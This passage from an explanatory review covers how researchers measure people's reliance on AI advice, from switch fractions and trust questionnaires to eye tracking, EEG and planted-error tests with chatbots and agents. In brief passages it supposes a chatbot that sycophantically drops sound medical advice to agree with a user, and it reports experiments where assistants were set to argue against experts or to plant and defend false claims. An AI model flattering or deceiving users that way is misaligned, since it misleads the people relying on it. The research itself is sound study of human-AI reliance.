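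The model also assumes that people's mistakes are spread evenly over the 15 wrong categories. This is doubtful, since people are more likely to mistake a blurred cat for a dog than for an oven. If the AI makes the same mistake, the model may attribute the person's error to reliance on the AI.

To check the results, the researchers ran a two-step experiment with 75 other people. The switching they observed followed the same general pattern as the model had inferred. People in both experiments relied on the AI more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when it was more accurate overall. The model also reproduced the main trends in answers the researchers had held back from it, but somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped. This is good evidence that the method can work, though the conditions were favourable because people knew the objects well and learned the right answer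 after every photograph.

The researchers also estimated that participants' strategies were in or near the top 10% of all possible strategies. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers generated the possible strategies by choosing switching probabilities at random. Many of these strategies would make little sense, such as switching more often when the AI is less confident.

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) presents a later model that covers several forms of AI assistance. It predicted people's decisions better than the alternatives tested, even with limited training data. But a model can predict final answers well and still be wrong about what people would have answered alone, so it still needs to be checked against observed switches.

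### Delegation

Some systems let people hand a case to the AI without first seeing its answer. The definition of over-reliance that Ibrahim and colleagues use includes delegating when this is undesirable, as well as accepting wrong output. The simplest measure is

**Delegation rate** = cases handed to the model ÷ all cases

Recording which cases people delegate to the model shows which ones they believe it should handle, and doesn't require them to give an initial answer. It cannot show whether they would recognise a wrong answer if they saw one.

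Person A from the earlier examples could decide the 50 clear photographs and delegate the 50 blurred ones to the AI. The expected number of right answers would be 45 on the clear photographs and 40 on the blurred ones, for the same total of 85 as the best switching policy. But the delegation rate would be 0.50 and the best switch fraction was 0.66, so the two figures are not interchangeable.

To judge whether A delegates well, researchers need to know how A would have done on the delegated cases. They can find out by asking A to decide a random sample of them anyway. They should also allow for effort, since people may delegate to save time even when they could decide the case better themselves.

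### Final accuracy

Comparing people's accuracy with and without advice is the most direct way to find out whether the advice helps. Only about five of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed made this comparison.

Campagner and colleagues offer several ways to express this effect. One is the ratio of the odds of being right with the AI to the odds without it. Person A was right in 70 of 100 cases alone and 78 with advice, so the ratio is (78 ÷ 22) ÷ (70 ÷ 30) = 1.52. Another is the number of decisions with advice it takes to avoid one mistake, which is 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 for A. An employer can easily compare the second figure with the cost of the system.

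People can raise their accuracy just by switching at random to the answers of a more accurate model. A stricter test is whether people with advice beat both their own unaided accuracy and the model's. Someone who switches at random will, on average, score between the two. To beat both, people must choose well when to switch, or find right answers that neither they nor the model had at first.

In the Irvine experiment, for example, one of the three AIs was less accurate than the participants, yet they did better with its help than without it. Random switching would have made them less accurate, so the improvement is evidence of selective reliance, even though the one-step design recorded no switches. Failing the test is harder to interpret, because someone who sensibly uses an AI far more accurate than they are may still have almost no chance of beating it.

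Researchers can use the rational benchmark of Guo and colleagues to see how much improvement was available.

| Measure | Data needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction, split by whether the model was right | Initial and final answers, advice and correct answers | How often do people take right and wrong advice that contradicts them? |
| Weight of advice | Numerical answers before and after numerical advice | How far do people move towards the advice? |
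| Probability reports | Probabilities before and after advice, and correct answers | Does advice change beliefs, and does it make them more accurate? |
| Comparison with a group without advice | Answers to the same cases from two similar groups, preferably with many people per case | How often does a group accept advice when nobody has to answer first? |
| Statistical model of reliance | Many answers with and without advice from the same people | How much does each person probably rely on advice in a one-step design? |
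| Delegation rate | Choices to delegate, plus the person's and the model's accuracy on a sample of delegated cases | Which cases do people leave to the model, and should they? |
| Final accuracy | Correct answers, and the accuracy of people with advice, people alone and the model alone | Does advice improve decisions, and do people with advice beat both? |

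## Can questionnaires or bodily signals replace tracking of answers?

A questionnaire is cheaper than most of these measures, needs no initial answer and suits almost any task, but it has not yet predicted people's answers well enough to replace a record of them. The same is true of interviews, eye tracking and recordings of brain activity, though they can also reveal things that answers don't. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which collected subjective measures, such as trust ratings, alongside measures of behaviour.

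### What a trust questionnaire asks

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most widely used trust questionnaire, which was designed for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, seven expressing trust and five expressing distrust. The version used in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) includes "The automated decision aid is dependable" and "I am wary of the automated decision aid". Some researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

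*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a single score can summarize answers to the questionnaire. In the study, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and filled in the questionnaire. A single score fitted their answers poorly, while separate scores for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. A person may find an AI dependable and still be wary of it, and an average would hide this.

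Questionnaire scores are also hard to compare between studies. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications change the wording of existing questionnaires, and researchers rarely check whether the new version still measures the same thing.

### How well trust ratings predict reliance

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 online participants use an AI fact-checker. For each of eight claims, participants saw the AI's verdict and its certainty, and could open the two documents behind the verdict. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation. Participants then chose to use the AI's prediction or do more research. After the task, they rated ten statements about trust, such as "I would characterise the AI system as honest".

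Participants who reported more trust used the AI's predictions more often. The correlation was 0.425, so reported trust accounted for about 18% of the variation between participants in how often they followed the AI. The questionnaire's ten statements covered opinions and intentions, not what participants had done.

If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.425 means that in about 64% of pairs of participants, the more trusting one also followed the AI more, compared with 50% by chance. The trust scale ran from 10 to 50, and the reported results imply that participants who scored ten points higher followed, on average, less than one more prediction out of eight.

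The true link may be stronger, because a measure based on eight decisions per person is noisy, and noise weakens correlations. But participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have reported more trust because they had found the predictions useful.

The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following the AI within each of the three groups. These are hard to reconcile with the positive overall correlation, because average trust and average use of the AI differed little between groups. Their average, −0.29, equals the overall correlation between trust and use of the evidence, so they may be mislabelled.

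Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a weaker link among 223 dermatologists, whose trust ratings accounted for 5.8% of the variation in their weight of advice. The dermatologists judged 24 images of skin lesions before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right on 19 of them.

More trusting dermatologists had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, so they accepted more right advice and more wrong advice. Their trust ratings seem to have reflected how readily they switched, with no sign that they reflected an ability to tell right advice from wrong. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The larger figures look like unsquared correlations.

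Srinivasan and Thomason report much higher correlations between trust and the switch fraction, from 0.80 to 0.95. Their participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every problem, which should predict the next decision better than one questionnaire at the end. But the researchers computed these correlations after pooling all disagreements at each trust level into one average, which removes most of the variation between people and cases.

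Pooling can greatly change the correlation between trust and switching. Suppose the switch fraction rises in equal steps from 0.30 at a trust rating of 0 to 0.60 at a rating of 10. The correlation between trust and the eleven average switch fractions is 1. If all ratings are equally common, the correlation between trust and individual decisions is only about 0.19.

One advantage of trust ratings over switches is that researchers can collect the ratings before the next decision. Srinivasan and Thomason used them to decide when to show an explanation supporting the AI's answer. Showing one only when trust was low reduced under-reliance in those cases by 13% to 31%. They could not accurately infer trust from the interactions alone.

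### Why trust and reliance can part

In the first speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, trust ratings and switching followed the same pattern, but they don't always. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people identify colours with an automated aid. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants' dependence on the aid followed its accuracy, but their trust ratings did not differ between the groups.

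Ratings and behaviour can also change at different speeds. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested 40 people in a driving simulator whose automated system sometimes swerved into the next lane. Drivers monitored the driving more as soon as the failure began and less as soon as it ended. Their trust also fell immediately, but it took time to recover.

Whether trust predicts reliance may depend on which decision researchers examine. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, more trusting participants were more likely to follow the AI when it identified the wrong ingredient as highest in carbohydrates. But trust did not correlate significantly with following the AI's suggestion as a whole.

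*Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of research on trust, found that ratings and behaviour did not fully match in several studies. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) measured switching and agreement because earlier work suggested that self-reported trust might not be a reliable guide to behaviour.

One reason for the discrepancies is that a trust rating describes a person's view of the AI, while a switch also depends on their view of their own accuracy. Suppose two doctors both think an AI is right 80% of the time. One thinks she is right 90% of the time, and the other thinks he is right 60%. They trust the AI equally, but only the second doctor has a general reason to switch. A single rating also misses differences between cases, since someone may trust an AI with clear photographs but not with blurred ones.

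People may also rely on a source for reasons other than its knowledge. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), researchers interviewed students and asked them to think aloud about answers from AI and from human experts. The students trusted the experts more but relied on AI more. According to the study, trust depended mainly on how knowledgeable a source seemed, while social barriers discouraged students from relying on experts. Making the experts seem more trustworthy would not remove those barriers.

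*Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) therefore recommends questionnaires for measuring trust and observed behaviour for measuring reliance.

### Asking people for their reasons

A switch looks the same whether someone checked the advice or simply gave in. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked participants in their maze experiments which of four descriptions best fitted how they had used the AI:

- They did not use it.
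- They solved the maze first and then compared their answer with the AI's.
- They looked at the AI's suggestion first and then checked it.
- They always chose the AI's suggestion.

Someone who checks every suggestion and someone who checks none could give the same final answers if the AI is always right. Asking them whether they checked the suggestions separates the two, but one reply about the whole session can't show which suggestions a person checked.

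Warren and colleagues asked participants for their reasons after every decision. Participants said they had used the evidence in 68% of decisions, the AI's explanation in 52% and their own knowledge in 20%. Those who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The researchers also recorded which documents participants opened. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three participants never opened any. These records support participants' reports that they consulted the evidence, but can't show whether they understood it or changed their decisions because of it.

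People may know what they looked at without knowing how it affected them. The two groups with written explanations reported using them in about 60% of decisions, while the third group, whose "explanation" only repeated the verdict and the certainty, reported using it in 34%. Yet the researchers detected no difference in how often the three groups followed the AI. The explanations may have changed how participants reached a decision more than what they decided, since only 55% to 57% of participants with written explanations opened every document, compared with 83% of those without.

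Participants who think aloud rely less on remembering their reasons afterwards. Warren and colleagues tried this with five people before the main experiment. The first participants had to decide whether each claim was true, and they often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then asked instead whether participants would use the AI's prediction. Final answers alone might not have revealed the problem, because someone who ignores an accurate AI can still agree with it most of the time.

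However, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that talking during a task adds mental effort and can change how people approach it.

### Where people look

Nagendran and colleagues used eye-tracking glasses to record the gaze of nineteen intensive-care doctors as they treated a mannequin in a simulated hospital room. The doctors prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation with four kinds of explanation and could change the doses.

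Doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. The extra attention went almost entirely to the recommendation, not to the explanations. The researchers found no strong evidence that how often doctors looked or blinked was related to how far they moved towards the AI's dose. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also did not correlate with how much they looked at them. A study of 19 people could easily miss a moderate relationship, but these results give no reason to use gaze as a substitute for recording prescriptions.

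Gaze may be more useful for studying whether people check advice. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had 56 clinically trained people examine 24 chest X-rays for fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was right for 18 of them. Half the participants could open an evidence card with instructions on which part of the X-ray to inspect and what to look for.

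When the AI was wrong, participants with access to the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds compared with 4.3). The researchers separately recorded active checks, such as zooming in or opening the card. The table shows what participants did with wrong advice. The second and fourth rows are calculated from the study's other figures.

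| Response to wrong advice | No evidence card | Evidence card available |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without a recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Accepted after a check | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Rejected after a check | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected without a recorded check | 33.9% | 31.5% |

Checking did not always reveal the error. Participants with access to the card still accepted the wrong advice a third of the time when they made a recorded check. Many others rejected it without a recorded check, perhaps because they could see the error without zooming in. The two groups' checks are not fully comparable because only one group had a card to open.

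Han and colleagues caution that looking back and forth may also signal uncertainty or a difficult case. The experiment had a one-step design, so it can't identify which participants who "accepted" wrong advice might have made the same mistake without it. Eye tracking can show that participants looked at the X-ray, but not what they would have answered alone.

### Brain activity

In *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argın and colleagues (2024) measured mental workload with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. This meant they did not have to rely on participants' own ratings of their workload. In the laboratory experiment, 34 people wore a 32-electrode cap while making decisions of varying difficulty with AI advice.

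Participants relied on the AI appropriately under low workload but tended to over-rely on it under high workload. Explanations made no significant difference in either case. This suggests that people may be worst at catching an AI's errors on decisions where they most need help.

The result does not establish that workload itself caused the over-reliance. Workload was high on difficult decisions, where people also tend to know less and may have good reason to defer to the AI. Researchers could separate the effect of workload from that of difficulty by giving participants an unrelated memory task during easy decisions, which would raise their workload without making the decisions harder.

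Zhang and colleagues still needed participants' answers to measure reliance, which they assessed with RAIR, RSR and accuracy with and without the AI. The EEG recordings helped explain when over-reliance occurred. To replace the answers, a brain signal would have to predict whether a person would accept a particular piece of advice. Workload alone is unlikely to predict that, because someone can think hard about advice and then either accept or reject it.

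## Does the measure work for conversations with language models?

In most experiments so far, people got a question with a few possible answers, followed by one piece of advice. Conversations with a language model rarely follow that format. They can lack an initial answer, a single piece of advice to compare it with, and a fixed set of options, all of which the switch fraction requires. They can also lack a known right answer, which is needed to split the switch fraction into correct-switch and wrong-switch rates.

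Suppose a woman with a sore knee uses a chatbot to plan a medical visit over ten messages. She starts with no idea whom to see and asks the chatbot. By the fifth message she has an opinion, but the chatbot helped her form it, so it isn't an initial answer. The chatbot first suggests a physiotherapist, then a doctor once she mentions a fever. If she books a doctor, she has followed its later advice and rejected its earlier advice. She books for next week, although the chatbot said this week, and takes four of the six questions it wrote for her. Even afterwards, it may be hard to say whether the plan was right, because the visit could have been sensible even if the doctor finds nothing serious.

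The chatbot may also be the one that switches. If a user says she would rather wait, a model that tends to agree with its users may drop its advice to go. They then agree, although she never changed her mind.

### The case for new measures

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that existing measures of reliance do not work for language models. Over many messages, a model can influence how someone sees a problem as well as what they decide. Its text can be partly right, and people may accept one sentence and doubt the next. People also use the same model for tasks with very different standards of success, and some tasks, such as giving relationship advice, have no agreed right answer.

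One question is whether someone who accepts a model's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. People seem to treat the two separately. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people compared three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. The adviser they most often wanted to ask, in 40% of choices, appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. The experiment didn't record whether anyone followed the advice, but a person who values an adviser for its reasons could learn a lot from it without ever switching to its recommendation.

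The correct-switch and wrong-switch rates require a known right answer, but the pooled switch fraction only compares a person's answers with the model's. Ibrahim and colleagues also write that the switch fraction presumes a known right answer, which is true only of the first two rates.

Some researchers propose measuring how much of a model's output people adopt over a whole session, how heavily they edit it, whether they check it, and how things turn out for them later. Others have kept the older measures and simplified the conversation instead.

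### A chat about one decision

In *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city that planned to install automatic flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, participants answered both questions again.

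The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone, but its style varied between four groups. Its tone was either neutral, or warm with praise and emojis, and it either tailored its explanations to the participant's job, studies or hobbies or didn't. The researchers didn't tell it what the participant had decided, so it could not adapt its position to please the participant.

The assistant never recommended a decision outright, but it argued that the budget was too high, so the researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following its advice. Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 166 switched, a switch fraction of 0.57.

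| Assistant | Switched from approval to rejection | Average fall in confidence in the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not personalised | 41/68 = 60% | 11.5 points |
| Neutral, personalised | 39/72 = 54% | 4.4 points |
| Warm, not personalised | 42/73 = 58% | 4.0 points |
| Warm, personalised | 44/78 = 56% | 8.2 points |

Warmth alone and personalisation alone each made the assistant less persuasive by the confidence measure, but the two together did not. Neither had a detectable effect on switching, but with about 70 people per group, a difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

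Second thoughts probably explain only a small part of the 0.57. Of the 116 people who had already rejected the budget, 11 (9.5%) changed to approval, against the assistant's arguments. The effect of the AI itself is less clear. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people tend to defer to an AI assistant over experts, but the assistant also gave its arguments last, and the experts could not reply. Participants might have switched as often after reading the same counterarguments on a printed page.

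Yazan and colleagues point out that switching can be measured without a correct answer. Their scenario had none, so they can't say whether the 166 people who switched made a better or a worse decision. The experiment also gave participants a list of questions to ask, although they could add their own. It therefore shows that the switch fraction can work for a conversation, as long as it is about one decision and the model keeps to one side. Jones and colleagues met the same conditions by assigning their model an answer to defend.

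### Questions that people can't answer alone

People often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, chose medical questions they didn't expect laypeople to be able to answer unaided, so they did not ask for initial answers. In September 2023, 404 online workers each answered eight yes/no questions. Three groups saw responses taken from Microsoft's AI search engine, which were right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half the responses began with an expression of doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI, and everyone could search the internet.

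| | No AI | AI without doubt | AI with first-person doubt | AI with general doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Correct answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Used their own internet search | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, while the smaller effects of general doubt could be due to chance. The gain in accuracy came from questions the AI got wrong.

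Because one group worked without AI, the method from *Beyond AI advice* can be used to estimate acceptance rates. That group gave the same answer as the AI on 77.9% of the questions the AI got right and 35.3% of those it got wrong. People who saw the AI's answers without any expression of doubt gave the same answer on 88.5% and 67.0%.

acceptance of right advice = (88.5 − 77.9) ÷ (100 − 77.9) = 0.48

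acceptance of wrong advice = (67.0 − 35.3) ÷ (100 − 35.3) = 0.49

These are rough estimates from four questions of each kind, but they give no sign that people could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Nearly everyone in the group without AI looked for the answer online, and most people with AI did not, so much of the AI's influence may have come from replacing a search that would have led to the right answer, rather than from changing opinions people already held. A two-step experiment that asked for an initial guess before any research would not have detected this effect.

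### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In August 2024, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with responses prepared using GPT-4o (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). Each question had two possible answers. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both. This experiment also measured agreement.

| Response contained | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
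|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, whereas sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. The first row looks odd because participants agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong. This is probably because the researchers had picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test got right, so most people would give the wrong answer anyway. The 78.2% therefore includes a lot of coincidental agreement, although this doesn't affect comparisons between rows.

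Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants followed wrong answers less often when the explanation was contradictory. But the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

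Both experiments used systems that newer models have surpassed, and the researchers chose how often the answers would be wrong, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people follow chatbots today. The effects of wording and sources are more likely to still hold, but they need retesting too.

### Edited and copied text

For longer texts, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another. Dividing the count by the length of the longer text gives a figure between 0 (identical) and 1 (entirely different). They propose comparing a person's own draft with the final version, which again requires something like an initial answer. If there is no draft, researchers can compare the final version with the model's text to see how much the person kept.

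The amount of text that people keep can be a poor indicator of how they judged it. Suppose a chatbot writes a 100-word note for the woman's doctor and gets the dose of one of her medicines wrong. If she corrects the dose and leaves everything else, the edit distance is 1/100, or 0.01, and she seems to have accepted the note almost blindly. If she rewrites 60 words to sound more like herself but leaves the wrong dose, the distance is 0.60, and she seems independent. Comparing the meaning of the texts, which Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest, would ignore changes of style but might still treat two doses as nearly the same. Someone would have to mark the statements that matter and check whether she changed each one.

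Counting the suggestions a person adopts over a session has a similar weakness. Once the woman accepts that she needs a doctor, she is likely to accept the chatbot's advice on what to ask the doctor and what to bring, so she might adopt nine suggestions after making only one real decision.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, dealt with the lack of a right answer by planting errors. They had 77 people use a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank survival equipment, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had instructions to include 11 false details about the article and 20 false claims about the trip, and to defend them if challenged. For these two tasks, the researchers measured over-reliance as

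planted errors left in the final text ÷ all planted errors

This works for open-ended writing and needs no initial answer, but it can't distinguish people who noticed an error from people who never saw it. In the trip task, the chatbot made a false claim only when the conversation reached the relevant topic, so someone who never asked about a museum scores the same as someone who saw a false ticket price and corrected it.

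A browser extension also recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. While planning the trip, people with high over-reliance copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and rarely edited the result. People with low over-reliance did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the pasted text. In the ranking task, nine people with high over-reliance paused, questioned the chatbot and then accepted its answer anyway. One reported arguing with it until "it convinced me".

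The link between copying and over-reliance is partly built into the measure, since pasting a paragraph that contains an error puts the error in the final text. Copying alone is weak evidence of over-reliance, because the logs also counted text that people pasted into the chatbot, and someone may copy a claim to look it up. Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and gave them 15 minutes per task, so some copying may have been a sensible way to finish on time. They acknowledge such alternative explanations and say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

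Logs of everyday chats would contain more realistic requests, but they wouldn't show what a person believed beforehand or did afterward. For example, if the woman's chat ends with "thanks", we can't tell whether she booked the appointment.

### Checking the answer

Researchers can also record whether people check what a model tells them. Someone who accepts or overrides a single recommendation often cannot check it on the spot, but *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can look facts up, ask for a new response or request an explanation.

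Clicks on sources are easy to count but hard to interpret. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked on a link in roughly a third of cases but said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources in about two thirds. Some may have misremembered, while others had read only the titles of the links. In the later experiment on explanations and sources, participants clicked on sources in 22% to 28% of cases, about equally often whether the model was right or wrong. The links may still have helped those who opened them, because 45 participants wrote that they had rejected an answer that conflicted with its sources.

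*The Decision to Verify* (2026), another study by Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, gave people both a chatbot and a web search. Many still relied on the chatbot. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on their existing views, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answers themselves. People who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but those who used a traditional web search did not. People may search most when a question is hard, so this doesn't show that searching is useless.

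A low rate of checking is a warning sign of over-reliance, but not proof of it. Checking isn't always worth the time, and a person who knows the subject can check an answer just by reading it.

### Later outcomes

When there is no right answer, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest asking whether people achieved what they wanted. They would call it over-reliance if someone relied on a model and did not achieve their goal, and under-reliance if someone failed without the model but would have succeeded with it.

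The definition of under-reliance requires that the other choice would have worked, but the definition of over-reliance does not. If the woman follows the chatbot's plan and the clinic cancels her appointment, she has over-relied by this definition, even if every other plan would have failed too. Adding that condition would fix the definition, but researchers can't observe what would have happened to her without the chatbot. Comparing chatbot users with people who planned without one would show only whether the chatbot helped on average.

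Another outcome to measure is what people can do on their own afterwards. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) examines how people's behaviour in a chat relates to their later performance without AI. Measuring this could reveal that someone who handed in perfect work learned nothing. Weaker students may ask for complete solutions because they are already struggling, so researchers also need to know how well people could do the task beforehand to separate the effect of the chat from prior ability.

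### Handing work to agents

AI agents carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, so the person may never form an answer or see the result. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) counted how often people handed tasks to an assistant when they could also do the work themselves. One group was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Some members delegated many tasks and others hardly any, and on average the group delegated only modestly more than people without that instruction. Yet this group clicked and moved between pages less than any other, which the study attributes to occasional handovers that each saved a lot of work. Counting delegated tasks can therefore understate how much of the work an agent does. Neither measure shows whether people inspected the results.

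Willingness to let an AI act is also different from willingness to hear its advice. When participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* considered new tasks, they refused all three advisers in 12% of cases if they would only consult the AI, 27% if it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% if it would act for them. The drafting tasks differed from the others, and all the choices were hypothetical. Still, a switch fraction measured with advice would probably not predict well how readily the same people delegate.

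Planted errors would be more useful here. In a test environment, researchers could give people an agent that makes known mistakes and record which results they open and which mistakes they catch:

share of errors caught = share of faulty results opened × share of errors noticed in those results

Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks and makes one mistake in each of ten of them. If a supervisor opens four of the ten faulty results and notices three of the mistakes, they catch 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 of the mistakes. This supervisor is fairly good at spotting mistakes but opens fewer than half of the faulty results. A prompt to open the risky results would help more than a better explanation of each one.

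### When to keep the switch fraction

The switch fraction remains useful when a conversation concerns a specific choice that the person could have made beforehand. For example, researchers could ask someone at the start of a chat whether they intend to see a doctor this week, and ask again at the end. They would also need to record which option the chatbot favoured, and analyse separately the chats in which it favoured neither or changed its position. The result would describe only that choice. As in other two-step experiments, researchers would need a control group to account for people who would have changed their minds without the chatbot's influence.

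If people have no real opinion at the start, forcing them to guess would only produce disagreements that mean little. It is then more informative to compare them with people who have no AI but can use whatever else they normally would. For writing, brainstorming and supervising agents, researchers should drop the switch fraction. They can plant errors to measure how well people catch mistakes in such work, if they also record which errors each person had a chance to see.
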